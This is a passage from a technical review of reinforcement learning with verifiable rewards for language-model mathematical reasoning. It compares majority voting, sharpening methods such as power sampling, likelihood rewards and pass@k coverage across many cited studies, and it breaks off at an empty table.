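Tight token limits usually reduce single-try accuracy more than majority-vote accuracy. Suppose half of a model's answers to a question run out of tokens and 60% of the finished ones are correct. Its single-try accuracy is 30%, but a large vote that ignores unfinished answers will almost always be right. If training then only teaches the model to finish, single-try accuracy doubles to 60%. The policy gains part of the vote's advantage without getting better at mathematics.

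Training usually improves models beyond helping them finish their answers. Of the 20 models, 16 already finished at least 93% of their physics answers at the training limit before training. For all 16, the finished answers became more accurate after training, which added 3.2 points on average. Physics was a small part of the training data wherever the developers stated the mix. On competition mathematics, models that finished at least 90% of the time before training gained about 8 points, counting only problems they finished both before and after training.

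A single try can also use more tokens after training because the answers are longer. In a GRPO run in *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026), the trained model's answers averaged 6,504 tokens and the base model's 3,248. The base model could write two answers for the same number of tokens, but this would not change the comparison much, because a vote over two samples with random tie-breaking is no more accurate than one sample. Kim and colleagues found no noticeable increase in length for either of their models, so longer answers don't explain how the trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B beat its base model's majority vote.

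### The per-question test

Averages can't show whether a trained model has absorbed the vote. Suppose the starting model's vote is right on 60 of 100 questions, and the trained model also answers 60 correctly. It may have learned exactly the answers that won the vote, or it may have lost some of them and gained others:

| Starting vote | Trained model | Vote absorbed | Partly different questions |
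|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 50 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 40 | 30 |

In the last column, the answer key has changed which questions the model can answer, although the total is the same. A third possibility is a model that answers every question correctly 60% of the time. To cover such cases, let V be the share of questions that the starting vote gets right. Let a be the trained model's average success rate on those questions, and b its average success rate on the rest. Then

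$$\text{pass@1}=V\,a+(1-V)\,b .$$

Three models can all score 60% with different values of a and b. A model that perfectly distills the vote has a = 1 and b = 0, the one in the last column of the table has a = 0.83 and b = 0.25, and the one that is right 60% of the time on every question has a = b = 0.6.

The published averages can at least rule out some cases. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, V is 72.0% and pass@1 after training is 74.2%. Even if the trained model never failed on a question the vote got right, it must have succeeded at least 7.9% of the time on the others. For Qwen2.5-3B, the averages are consistent with both b = 0 and a = 0.83, and b = 0.30 and a = 0.74, so we can't conclude much from them.

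The votes after training are more informative, since perfectly distilling the base model's vote would never change which answer wins. The majority-vote accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 72.0% to 80.8%, so at least 44 of the 500 questions went from a wrong majority to a right one, and more if any went the other way. Training this model clearly did more than distil the vote. The evidence is weaker for Qwen2.5-3B, where the minimum is 15 questions and a few very close votes could account for part of that.

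*Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) found a much larger change with Qwen2.5-7B. One of its tasks is to schedule as many activities as possible. When only the exact schedule counted as correct, the majority vote was right on about 0.4% of problems before training and about 34% after. The other task is to find the longest increasing subsequence in a list of numbers. Training improved the vote on the subsequence's length, but the trained models still rarely produced the right subsequence, so the better vote may reflect a shortcut to the length rather than a better method.

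### Results by difficulty

Kim and colleagues ran something close to the per-question test, but they sorted questions by the starting model's success rate instead of by whether its majority vote was right. The table shows how much Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's success rate changed on the training questions. The middle column is the chance that a GRPO group of eight answers from the starting model includes a correct one.

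| Correct answers among 256, before training | Chance of at least one in a group of 8 | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | near zero | +0.5 points |
| 1–4 | 3–12% | +0.6 points |
| 17–64 | 42–90% | +24.7 points |
| 65–128 | 90–99.6% | +36.6 points |

The improvement follows the middle column closely. When a group contains no correct answer, the updates come only from easier questions in the same batch. Kim and colleagues think these updates can even make correct answers to hard questions less likely. Of the 18 MATH-500 questions that had one to four correct answers before training, eleven stayed in that range and three dropped to zero.

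After training, the model answered 65 of the 78 test questions in the 65–128 range correctly more than half the time. The correct answer to many of these questions had probably won the vote already, so learning to give the majority answer could explain much of this gain. The 17–64 range is more interesting because a correct answer with a probability between 7% and 25% wins the vote only if the wrong answers are well scattered, but a group of eight samples will often include it. Question B from the first section is a similar case.

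A verifier therefore improves on the majority vote mainly on questions of medium difficulty, where the correct answer appears regularly in the samples but isn't the most common one. On easier questions the verifier and the vote agree, and on the hardest ones the samples rarely include a correct answer for the verifier to reward. How far training with a verifier can improve on the vote should depend on how many questions are in this middle range.

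Wang and colleagues compared the initial vote with the trained model question by question, but only for label-free training. Training with true labels should produce more gains on the questions that the vote got wrong. Kim and colleagues' samples would be enough to check this.

### The same answer key with a different training method

Kim and colleagues also tried to get the same improvement by filtering. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on up to eight correct answers per training question, taken from the 256 answers to each. Accuracy on the training questions rose from 64.0% to 74.7%, but accuracy on MATH-500 rose only from 62.6% to 63.4%. This is far below the starting model's majority vote of 72.0%, although filtering used the same model, questions and answer key as reinforcement learning. (The starting score of 62.6% differs slightly from the 60.6% above.)

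When Kim and colleagues fine-tuned the starting model on correct answers from the trained model instead, it reached 74.2% on MATH-500, about the same as reinforcement learning. They conclude that reinforcement learning produces good responses that the starting model's distribution did not contain. That seems too strong, because eight correct answers per question will mostly be typical ones, and the distribution could have contained a better but rarer kind of solution that made up little of the fine-tuning data. GRPO takes new samples throughout training, so it can make such solutions common over many small updates. The experiment does show that two correct solutions to the same question can differ a lot in how much a model learns from them, and that difference can't be detected with an answer key or a vote.

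### Voting again after training

If training has moved the benefit of voting into the policy, another vote should add less than it did before. This holds for every row in the table of paired figures:

| Starting model and questions | Gain from voting, before | Gain from voting, after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH-500 | 11.4 points | 6.6 points |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, training questions | 12.8 points | 1.2 points |
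| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 21.6 points | 15.9 points |
| Qwen2.5-3B, training questions | 21.6 points | 14.3 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, five benchmarks | 22.4 points | 15.4 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, five benchmarks | 26.4 points | 12.6 points |

On its training questions, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B gets almost the full benefit of sampling in a single try, and drawing 256 samples adds only 1.2 points. On new questions, voting still helps considerably.

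The gain from voting can also shrink because the vote gets worse, as happened for three of the four models in *Adapter Thickets*. After full training, the vote's accuracy was 4.8 points below the starting model's for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 1.7 points below for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and 4.1 points below for Llama. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, it was 0.3 points above. Llama's gain from voting fell by 13.8 points, of which 9.7 came from better single answers and 4.1 from the less accurate vote.

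These averages depend heavily on Countdown. About two thirds of the 4.8-point drop comes from that one puzzle, where results varied widely across the three repetitions (a standard deviation of 18 points). The models had trained on MATH problems, not on Countdown. But the vote also fell on GSM8K for all four models, by 0.7 to 4.0 points, with little variation between repetitions. Averaged over the three ordinary mathematics benchmarks, it fell by 1 to 4 points for every model, including the one whose overall average rose.

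Williams and colleagues attribute the decline to a loss of diversity. A vote can correct a mistake only if most of the samples don't share it, and training made the samples' errors more alike. For Llama, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 early in training to 0.46 at the end. This correlation needs careful interpretation, though. If p is the success rate on a question and the samples are independent, the correlation between the errors of two samples across a set of questions is

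$$\rho=\frac{\operatorname{Var}(p)}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)},$$

where p̄ is the average success rate. For questions A and B, with success rates of 40% and 30%, it is about 0.01. If training distils the vote perfectly, the rates become 100% and 0%, and the correlation rises to 1. The unlimited vote is right on one of the two questions both before and after. A higher correlation is therefore what we should expect when a model absorbs its vote, whether or not the vote gets worse.

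A majority vote over many samples loses accuracy only if the correct answer stops being the most common one on some questions. Training with an answer key would never cause this if each question were trained independently, because it only makes correct answers more likely. The benchmark questions were new to these models, so the loss must have come from updates on other questions that changed the shared weights.

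The result also depends on the number of votes. With 16 votes, the fully trained models were on average as accurate as the starting models, but with 160 votes they were 2.6 points worse. The trained Llama model went from 1.8 points ahead to 4.1 points behind. A trained model usually favours its leading answer by a wider margin, so a small vote finds that answer reliably. The starting model needs more samples to find its leading answer, but with enough of them it is right more often. The trained model may therefore be the better choice when only a few samples can be drawn, but the starting model may do better with hundreds.

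The decline came late in training. Llama's majority-vote accuracy rose from 55.6% to 58.5% after 125 steps, then fell to 51.5% by step 500, although its one-try accuracy rose overall. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct also peaked at step 125, with 55.3%, and ended at 51.6%. The two larger Qwen models never exceeded the majority-vote accuracy of their starting versions at the checkpoints tested.

In contrast, the vote improved in the experiments by DeepSeek and by Kim and colleagues. Kim and colleagues' models had not been through instruction tuning, so they had more to gain from learning to present an answer. DeepSeek started from an instruction-tuned model but used a KL penalty and batches of 1,024. Williams and colleagues used no KL penalty and based each update on 32 answers to four questions. Such noisy updates, without a penalty to keep the policy near its starting point, could plausibly change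 the most common answers to unrelated questions. Williams and colleagues did not test whether a KL penalty would prevent this.

Their own remedy is to divide the training questions at random among several copies of the model. They train a small set of added weights, called an adapter, for each copy on its share of the questions, then have the copies vote together. They call the group of adapters a thicket. With the same training budget and 160 votes in total, thickets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 adapters all scored higher by majority vote than the single fully trained adapter on every model. With at least four adapters, a thicket's vote was often above the starting model's and never more than 0.8 points below it.

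Part of this advantage comes from training each adapter for fewer steps. A single adapter stopped after as many steps as one member of the thicket had similar majority-vote accuracy, though the thicket did better in 10 of 16 comparisons and tied in one. Splitting the training has a clearer benefit with 8 or 16 adapters. There, the thicket's members kept 63% to 78% of the gain in one-try accuracy on the two models where that gain was substantial, compared with 8% to 66% for the adapter stopped early.

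## Sharpening the base model without a task reward

Training with an answer key may work partly by making the model give its most likely answers more often. If reinforcement learning does nothing else, researchers should be able to reach the same accuracy by concentrating the base model's distribution directly, without an answer key.

### Likelihood as the selector

Huang and colleagues, who studied sharpening in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, concentrate on the simplest possible selector, the base model's own log-likelihood:

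$$r_{\text{self}}(x,y)=\log\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x).$$

A perfectly sharpened model would always give the base model's most likely response. A model needs training to do this because that response is hard to find. One pass through the network gives the probability of a complete response, but finding the most likely one is NP-hard in the worst case, meaning no known algorithm does it efficiently for every model. Sharpening does this search during training.

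Huang and colleagues analyse two ways of doing so. One draws N responses to each prompt, keeps the likeliest and fine-tunes the model on it. The other uses the log-likelihood as the reward in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight β. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+1/\beta},$$

so a weaker penalty raises the base probabilities to a higher power.

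Their main guarantee is that fine-tuning on the most likely samples works if there are enough prompts and samples and the base model has enough coverage, which is the probability it already gives to the responses the search is meant to find. They prove that this method is optimal in the worst case, although a variant that adapts the number of samples to each prompt can beat the bound. Reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can work without coverage.

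Coverage is hard to satisfy for long answers. A response of 600 tokens, each with a probability of 95%, has a total probability of about 4 in 10¹⁴. In practice, best-of-N sampling finds a response that is more likely than usual, but not the most likely one.

The guarantee also covers only likelihood, so whether sharpening improves accuracy must be tested empirically. Across seven models and six tasks, Huang and colleagues found that the most likely of 50 samples was often more accurate than a greedy answer. Fine-tuning on such samples also improved accuracy in the cases they tried, so training can amortize this search.

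### Power sampling

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, sharpen a model without training it. They draw whole answers from the power distribution,

$$p_\alpha(y\mid x)\;\propto\;p(y\mid x)^\alpha,$$

usually with α = 4. An answer that is twice as likely as another under the base model becomes 16 times as likely.

This differs from lowering the sampling temperature, which raises the probabilities of the next token to a power and rescales them at every step. Suppose a solution can begin with "Let" (40%) or "Since" (60%). After "Let", there is only one way to continue. After "Since", there are three equally likely ways, so each of those complete texts has a probability of 20%. With a power of 2, the probabilities are:

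| Complete text | Base model | Temperature ½ at each token | Power 2 over complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one starting with "Let" | 40% | 31% | 57% |
| Each of the three starting with "Since" | 20% | 23% | 14% |

Lowering the temperature makes the most likely text less likely in this example. It compares 0.4² with 0.6² and so favours "Since", regardless of how that probability is split among continuations. The power distribution squares the probability of each complete text before adding them up, which gives 0.16 for "Let" and 3 × 0.04 = 0.12 for "Since". *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the general result that, compared with a lower temperature, the power distribution favours tokens whose continuations are more concentrated. Choosing a token this way requires information about what could follow it, as tree search does.

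No one can add up p(y)^α over all possible texts, so Karan and Du use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which needs only ratios of probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at temperature 1/α.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything from there to the end of the block.
3. The program accepts the new text y′ in place of the old text y with probability

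$$\min\left\{1,\;\frac{p(y')^\alpha\,q(y\mid y')}{p(y)^\alpha\,q(y'\mid y)}\right\},$$

where q(y′ | y) is the chance of proposing y′ from y.

4. After ten rewriting attempts, the model adds the next block.

When α = 4 and the two proposal probabilities are equal, the program accepts new text that is half as likely as the old text about 6% of the time. With unlimited rewriting, the results would follow the power distribution exactly. Even with ten attempts per block, an average answer uses about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. *Power-SMC* (2026) reports that a different sampler for the same distribution reaches comparable accuracy and runs 7 to 40 times faster.

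Karan and Du compared power sampling with GRPO trained on MATH:

| Model and benchmark | Base | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
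| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |

On MATH-500, power sampling comes within four points of GRPO for both Qwen models. But 60% to 80% of its gain over the base model comes from a lower temperature, so whole-answer sharpening adds 3 to 8 points. We can learn little about reinforcement learning in general from the Phi comparison, because that GRPO run barely improved mathematics and made programming worse. The Qwen programming results are more interesting, because power sampling beat GRPO by 4 to 6 points on a subject GRPO had not trained on.

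Karan and Du also found that GRPO's answers come mostly from the base model's highest-likelihood region. This supports the view that reinforcement learning sharpens the base model, but it doesn't show that sharpening is all it does.

### A test on harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang and colleagues ran power sampling on three other base models, with the same α and number of rewriting attempts. On MATH-500, it scored 2.4 to 3.5 points higher than ordinary sampling, while GRPO scored 13 points higher. Their baseline used a temperature of 0.6, so it already included some of the gain from sharpening, unlike Karan and Du's baseline.

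On the AIME competitions of 2024 and 2025, power sampling was no better than greedy decoding. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 16.7% and 20.4%, against 20.0% and 23.3% for greedy decoding and about 26% for the GRPO model. The share of AIME answers without a final result rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. Rewarding likelihood may directly cause repetition, since text that a model has already written several times becomes very predictable to it. But the 8,192-token limit also made the blocks longer while keeping ten attempts per block, so the sampler may have been further from its target than in the original experiments.

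Zhang and colleagues then tested what GRPO does that sharpening doesn't. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write the AIME solutions but inserted the GRPO model's most likely next token wherever it differed from the base model's. Replacing about 4% of tokens this way raised one-try accuracy from 10.0% to 18.4%, almost the GRPO model's 19.3%. Every such solution began with "Alright", and that opening alone raised the base model's accuracy to 13.2%. When they kept the opening but used the base model's most likely token wherever the two differed, accuracy reached only 14.7%. Most of the remaining gain therefore came from choosing different tokens, not from choosing the base model's most likely token more consistently.

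### Likelihood and correctness

For sharpening to help on a question, the correct answers to that question must be likelier than the wrong ones. Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, give the relevant formula. If r(y) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,\mathbb E_{p_\alpha}[r]=\operatorname{Cov}_{p_\alpha}\!\big(r(y),\,\log p(y\mid x)\big).$$

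A small increase in α improves accuracy on a question if correctness and log-likelihood are positively correlated across its answers, and lowers accuracy if they are negatively correlated.

Zenn and Geiping measured the relationship between an answer's likelihood and its correctness for eight decoding methods on six benchmarks. Across questions in the same dataset, likelier answers were usually correct more often, especially on MATH-500. Among several answers to the same question, the relationship was inconsistent, though it tended to be stronger where the model was right more often. Changing a method's settings almost always produced likelier text, but it lowered accuracy about as often as it raised it.

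The pattern across questions may arise because a model is both confident and correct on easy questions. The pattern helps in deciding which questions to trust the model on, but sharpening can't use it, because sharpening only shifts probability among answers to the same question. The same caution applies to Huang and colleagues' plot showing that correct solutions to MATH problems are more likely than wrong ones, because it pools solutions to different problems.

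### Marginal sharpening

Power sampling weights each wording of a solution separately, even when several wordings give the same answer. In the example above, suppose the text starting with "Let" gives the answer 12, and all three texts starting with "Since" give 15. The most likely text gives 12, but 15 is the more likely answer, with a total probability of 60%.

Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, apply the power to final answers instead. They first add up the probabilities of all reasoning z that leads to an answer a, then sharpen the total:

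$$m(a\mid x)=\sum_z \pi(z,a\mid x),\qquad p_\alpha(a\mid x)\;\propto\;m(a\mid x)^\alpha .$$

With α = 2, the answer 12 has a probability of 31% under marginal sharpening and 57% under power sampling. As α grows, marginal sharpening converges to 15, the winner of an unlimited majority vote, while power sampling converges to 12. Perfect marginal sharpening would therefore have the same accuracy as an unlimited majority vote. Perfect sharpening of complete texts would have the accuracy of the single most likely text, which could be higher or lower than the vote's.

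The method approximates this distribution for a whole number K by sampling K separate pieces of reasoning and then writing one shared answer. At each step of the answer, it multiplies a token's probabilities given each piece of reasoning, so it favours tokens that fit all of them. Unlike voting, this doesn't require answers to match exactly, so it also works for programs.

With Qwen3-4B and 32 pieces of reasoning per problem, split into groups of four, marginal sharpening scored 84.2% on MATH-500. Majority voting scored 84.8%, ordinary sampling 70.9%, and power sampling lower still. On HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, marginal sharpening scored 91.5%, power sampling 89.0%, and ordinary sampling 84.3%. Marginal sharpening took about 3 minutes per problem, compared with 115 for power sampling.

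Some of this gain probably comes from producing finished answers where ordinary sampling would have run out of tokens, as with majority votes under tight token limits. The limit was 8,192 tokens, and cutting it to 2,048 lowered the accuracy of ordinary sampling on MATH-500 from 70.9% to 29.2%.

### Training for likelihood and training for correctness

The experiments so far compare a sampler with a trained model. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, made a more direct comparison by running the same reinforcement learning procedure with two different rewards. One was the base model's log-likelihood of the answer and the other was its correctness, with no KL penalty in either case. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct for 500 steps on MATH, and Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 for 1,000 steps on a different collection of problems. The tests include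 Minerva, a set of quantitative reasoning problems, and the 2025 HMMT competition. All figures are percentages, and power sampling uses α = 4:

| Model and benchmark | Base, one try | Base, vote of 16 | Power sampling | Likelihood reward, best checkpoint | Likelihood reward, end | Correctness reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH-500 | 58.3 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 63.5 | 19.6 | 66.9 |
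| Qwen2.5-3B, Minerva | 23.0 | 27.2 | 30.7 | 25.2 | 10.4 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 38.2 | 49.3 | 46.3 | 40.9 | 1.9 | 51.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Minerva | 10.8 | 14.3 | 19.3 | 12.2 | 0.4 | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5 | 37.8 | 27.6 | 35.4 | 12.0 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 27.6 | 30.0 | 24.4 | 28.5 | 19.9 | 32.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, HMMT 2025 | 9.4 | 12.2 | 6.9 | 13.6 | 4.9 | 16.6 |

The likelihood reward improved every score at first but then caused all three models to collapse. Stopping early avoids this, but choosing the best checkpoint requires questions with known answers. Training for correctness was stable and ended with higher scores on every benchmark.

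The correctness-trained models also matched or exceeded the base model's majority vote in all seven rows. The margins are small, between 0 and 5 points, and the vote used 16 samples, which makes it a weaker baseline than the votes of 160 or 256 samples in earlier comparisons.

The collapse happens because each additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number no greater than one, which favours short answers. A 10-token guess with a probability of 50% per token has a total probability of about 1 in 1,000. A careful 300-token solution with 95% per token has a total probability of about 2 in 10 million, so the guess is almost 5,000 times as likely. During training, Qwen3-4B's likelihood reward kept rising while its answers became shorter and, after an initial improvement, less accurate, so the problem was the objective rather than the optimisation. The same bias may explain why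 total log-probability was a poor way to choose among Codex programs.

Mittal and colleagues checked this explanation by scoring a fixed number of tokens, whether or not the model had finished its answer. The likelihood-trained models then scored 60.0% for Qwen2.5-3B and 44.5% for Llama on MATH-500. Models trained for correctness under the same rule reached 65.8% and 50.6%. The advantage of short answers therefore explains the collapse, but the models trained for correctness still scored about 6 points higher.

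Gentler sharpening avoids much of the damage. Mittal and colleagues also trained models to match a power distribution with α = 1.25, without a correctness reward. At the end of training, Qwen3-4B scored 35.2% on AIME 2024 and 15.3% on HMMT, not far below the 40.9% and 16.6% it reached when trained with a correctness reward. With α = 4, it scored 23.0% and 8.3%, worse than before training.

### Why power sampling didn't collapse

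Karan and Du also used α = 4, but their answers were slightly longer than the base model's (679 tokens versus 600). Their sampler starts from an ordinary low-temperature answer and makes only ten rewriting attempts per block, so it probably never finds the very short texts that a full optimisation would favour. Mittal and colleagues likewise attribute the success of sharpening at test time to limited search, which would mean that power sampling works partly because it doesn't reach its stated target.

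Their power-sampling figures may be too low, however. With α = 1, power sampling targets the base model itself, so it should score the same as ordinary sampling. In their tests, it scored 47.7% instead of 58.3% with Qwen2.5-3B on MATH-500, and 22.4% instead of 29.5% with Qwen3-4B on AIME 2024. Something in the implementation or test conditions apparently lowered the scores. The evidence for poor results on hard problems therefore depends more on the separate test by Zhang and colleagues.

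*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) shows that training on power samples can work if it corrects for length. The method draws 16 candidate answers from the model being trained and weights each by the fourth power of its probability under a frozen copy of the model. It gives finished candidates the same average penalty per token as unfinished ones, so stopping early brings no benefit. A second loss term keeps the model from putting all its probability on one answer. On 250 MATH-500 problems, sampling with 16 candidates had raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy from 66.8% to 79.2%, and the trained model achieved 94% of that gain with a single answer.

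The trained model also beat GRPO by 3.8 points on MATH-500, but this is weak evidence that sharpening is better, because the standard error was about 2.9 points and there were only 600 training prompts. Many of GRPO's groups provided no signal because their answers were all correct or all wrong. The more relevant result is that the method added 4.4 points to a DeepSeek mathematics model that had already been through reinforcement learning. If that earlier training had simply sharpened the model as far as was useful, further sharpening should have added little.

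### Self-training without selection

A model's distribution can also become more concentrated when nobody selects its outputs. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) had Qwen3-1.7B answer 3,000 trivia questions and trained it on every answer, right or wrong, for five rounds. The entropy of its answers fell by 60% over four rounds.

In theory, this shouldn't happen, because ∇log π averages to zero over exact samples from the current policy. Sumit and colleagues traced the sharpening to two common practices that break this condition:

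- They used top-p sampling with a threshold of 95%, which keeps only the most probable tokens needed to reach a total of 95%. If one token has a probability of 96%, the sampler always picks it, and training then pushes it towards 100%. This applied to 73% of tokens at the start and 90% after five rounds.
- They trained on each answer twice. By the second pass, the model has changed, so the answer is no longer a fresh sample from it, and the update pulls the model further towards that one answer.

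In the standard loop, the model kept 79.5% of its entropy from one round to the next. This rose to 85.6% with exact sampling and to 94.4% with a single pass over the answers. With both changes, entropy stayed flat, going from 0.292 in the first round to 0.296 four rounds later, but this result comes from only one run. Training on half the answers twice, which takes the same number of steps as a single pass over all of them, kept only 88.1%, so the amount of training doesn't explain the whole difference.

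In the standard loop, accuracy on a separate set of multiple-choice questions hardly changed, going from 57.3% to 56.7%, but it fell from 86.7% to 80.0% on the fifth of questions where the model was most confident.

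## Solutions the base model almost never samples

In practice, the sampling bound is the claim that training can't take a model beyond the questions that the base model already solves in many tries. Any test of this claim depends on the number of samples, because a question with a real chance of success can still produce nothing but wrong answers:

| Samples drawn | Success probability at which all of them are wrong one time in twenty |
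|---|---|
| 32 | 8.9% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 256 | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 4,096 | 0.073% |
| 16,384 | 0.018% |

A correct answer that never appears in 32 samples could still have a probability of almost 9% per sample, while one that never appears in 16,384 samples is probably rarer than 1 in 5,000.

### Where the pass@k curves cross

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared RLVR-trained models with the models they started from. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They drew 128 samples per question on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Minerva, and 1,024 on the smaller AIME 2024 and AMC sets. They also tested two programming models and one that solves mathematics problems that include images.

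With one sample, the trained models were ahead. As k grew, the base models overtook them, usually at tens or hundreds of samples. On Minerva, the 32B base model led by about 9 points at 128 samples. The pattern also held on AIME 2024 for DAPO-32B, a strong model trained with a variant of GRPO that discards groups whose answers are all right or all wrong.

The trained models also solved almost no problems that their starting models had missed. Qwen2.5-7B solved 23 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, and its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. On a stretch of about 50 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, only one of which the starting model had not solved.

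Some of the base model's successes could be lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the solutions to questions that a model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such questions, and the trained model to 23 of 25. For AIME 2024, they first removed problems that a model could occasionally guess without reasoning. The base model then had a sound solution to 5 of 6 hard problems, excluding one unclear case, and the trained model had one for 4 of 6.

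Yue and colleagues conclude that the trained models' reasoning remains bounded by that of their base models. They also claim that every reasoning path of the trained model already exists in the base model, but the evidence for this is thin. It comes from the perplexity of solutions to two AIME problems, with 16 solutions to each from the trained model. Perplexity measures how improbable a text of T tokens is under a model, on average per token:

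$$\exp\Big(-\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big).$$

Perplexity equals 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 100%, and it grows as the tokens become less probable. Under the base model, the trained model's solutions had perplexities near the low end of the range for the base model's own solutions. They were therefore typical of what the base model writes, but two problems are too few to establish this for all solutions.

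Yue and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves on 2,000 competition problems and drew 256 samples per question. These runs show that the loss of coverage depends on how long training lasts:

| GRPO steps | New competition problems, pass@1 | New competition problems, pass@256 | MATH-500, pass@1 | MATH-500, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% | 34.5% | 96.2% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% | 74.4% | 97.2% |
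| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% | 75.4% | 96.0% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% | 76.3% | 95.4% |

Most of the gain in pass@1 came in the first 150 steps, with almost no loss of coverage. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 on the new competition problems by only 3 points and lowered pass@256 by more than 4. In a comparison of six training algorithms, all six finished with slightly higher pass@256 than the base model on MATH-500. Coverage therefore does narrow in long runs, but these results don't suggest that the narrowing begins as soon as training does.

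In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) give a likely explanation for the narrowing. They drew 256 solutions per problem and grouped those with similar wording. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on AIME 2025, reinforcement learning reduced the average number of distinct wrong solutions per problem from 97.1 to 41.1, but it also reduced the average number of distinct correct ones from 4.4 to 2.3. A problem can still be solved after the model loses one of several correct approaches, but pass@k falls if the only approach that worked becomes too rare to sample.

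### Right answers with wrong reasoning

Answers to AIME problems are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a program that guesses at random has a 64% chance of hitting the right answer at least once in 1,024 tries. A base model could therefore catch up with the RL-trained model at large k (the number of samples per problem) by guessing answers without solving the problems.

In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a stricter measure, CoT-pass@k. It counts a sample as correct only if both the answer and the chain of thought (CoT), the model's written reasoning, are right. Reading so many solutions by hand is impractical, so they had an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judge each one several times. They then inspected cases where a model had a few correct answers but the judge rejected the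 reasoning behind all of them.

A comparison of Qwen2.5-32B, the base model, with DAPO-32B, the trained model, used up to 1,024 samples per question on AIME and AMC and up to 128 on MATH-500 and Minerva. Under ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up, as in the earlier study. Under CoT-pass@k, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k. The two models differed little on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model could solve most problems with correct reasoning given enough tries, and training brought no improvement on Minerva.

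This weakens the evidence from AIME considerably. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found mostly sound reasoning, but they covered only a few AIME problems and a smaller model. Lucky guesses are less likely to explain the base model's lead on Minerva, where many answers are free-form.

The gap on AIME may overstate the effect of training for two reasons. The judge may be harsher on the base model's style of writing, and the trained model writes much more per sample. According to *The Invisible Leash*, the trained model's answers on AIME 2024 average 6,908 tokens, compared with 1,247 for the base model. The base model could therefore produce about 5,700 samples with the tokens the trained model uses for 1,024.

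In programming, where passing every test by luck is very unlikely, the results differ between models. Yue and colleagues saw the base model catch up with the trained model. Wen and colleagues found that AceReason-Nemotron-7B stayed ahead of its starting model on most of the six versions of LiveCodeBench they tested, with up to 1,024 samples. They also found that Skywork-OR1 stayed ahead of its starting model on the latest version, though with many samples it led only on the medium and hard problems.

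### Questions gained and lost

In average pass@k, losses on some questions can offset gains on others. *The Invisible Leash* counts gains and losses separately, using 4,096 or 8,192 samples per mathematics question, 1,024 to 16,384 per logic puzzle, and 1,024 or 2,048 on other tasks.

The main case is ProRL, a recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning that starts from a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek's R1. ProRL uses GRPO with several changes meant to keep the model exploring. One periodically replaces the reference model in the KL penalty with a newer version, so that the penalty doesn't hold the policy near its starting point. According to Wen and colleagues, ProRL's developers suspected that earlier experiments had covered too few subjects and stopped before real exploration could begin.

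| Trained model | Solved before and after | Gained | Lost | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
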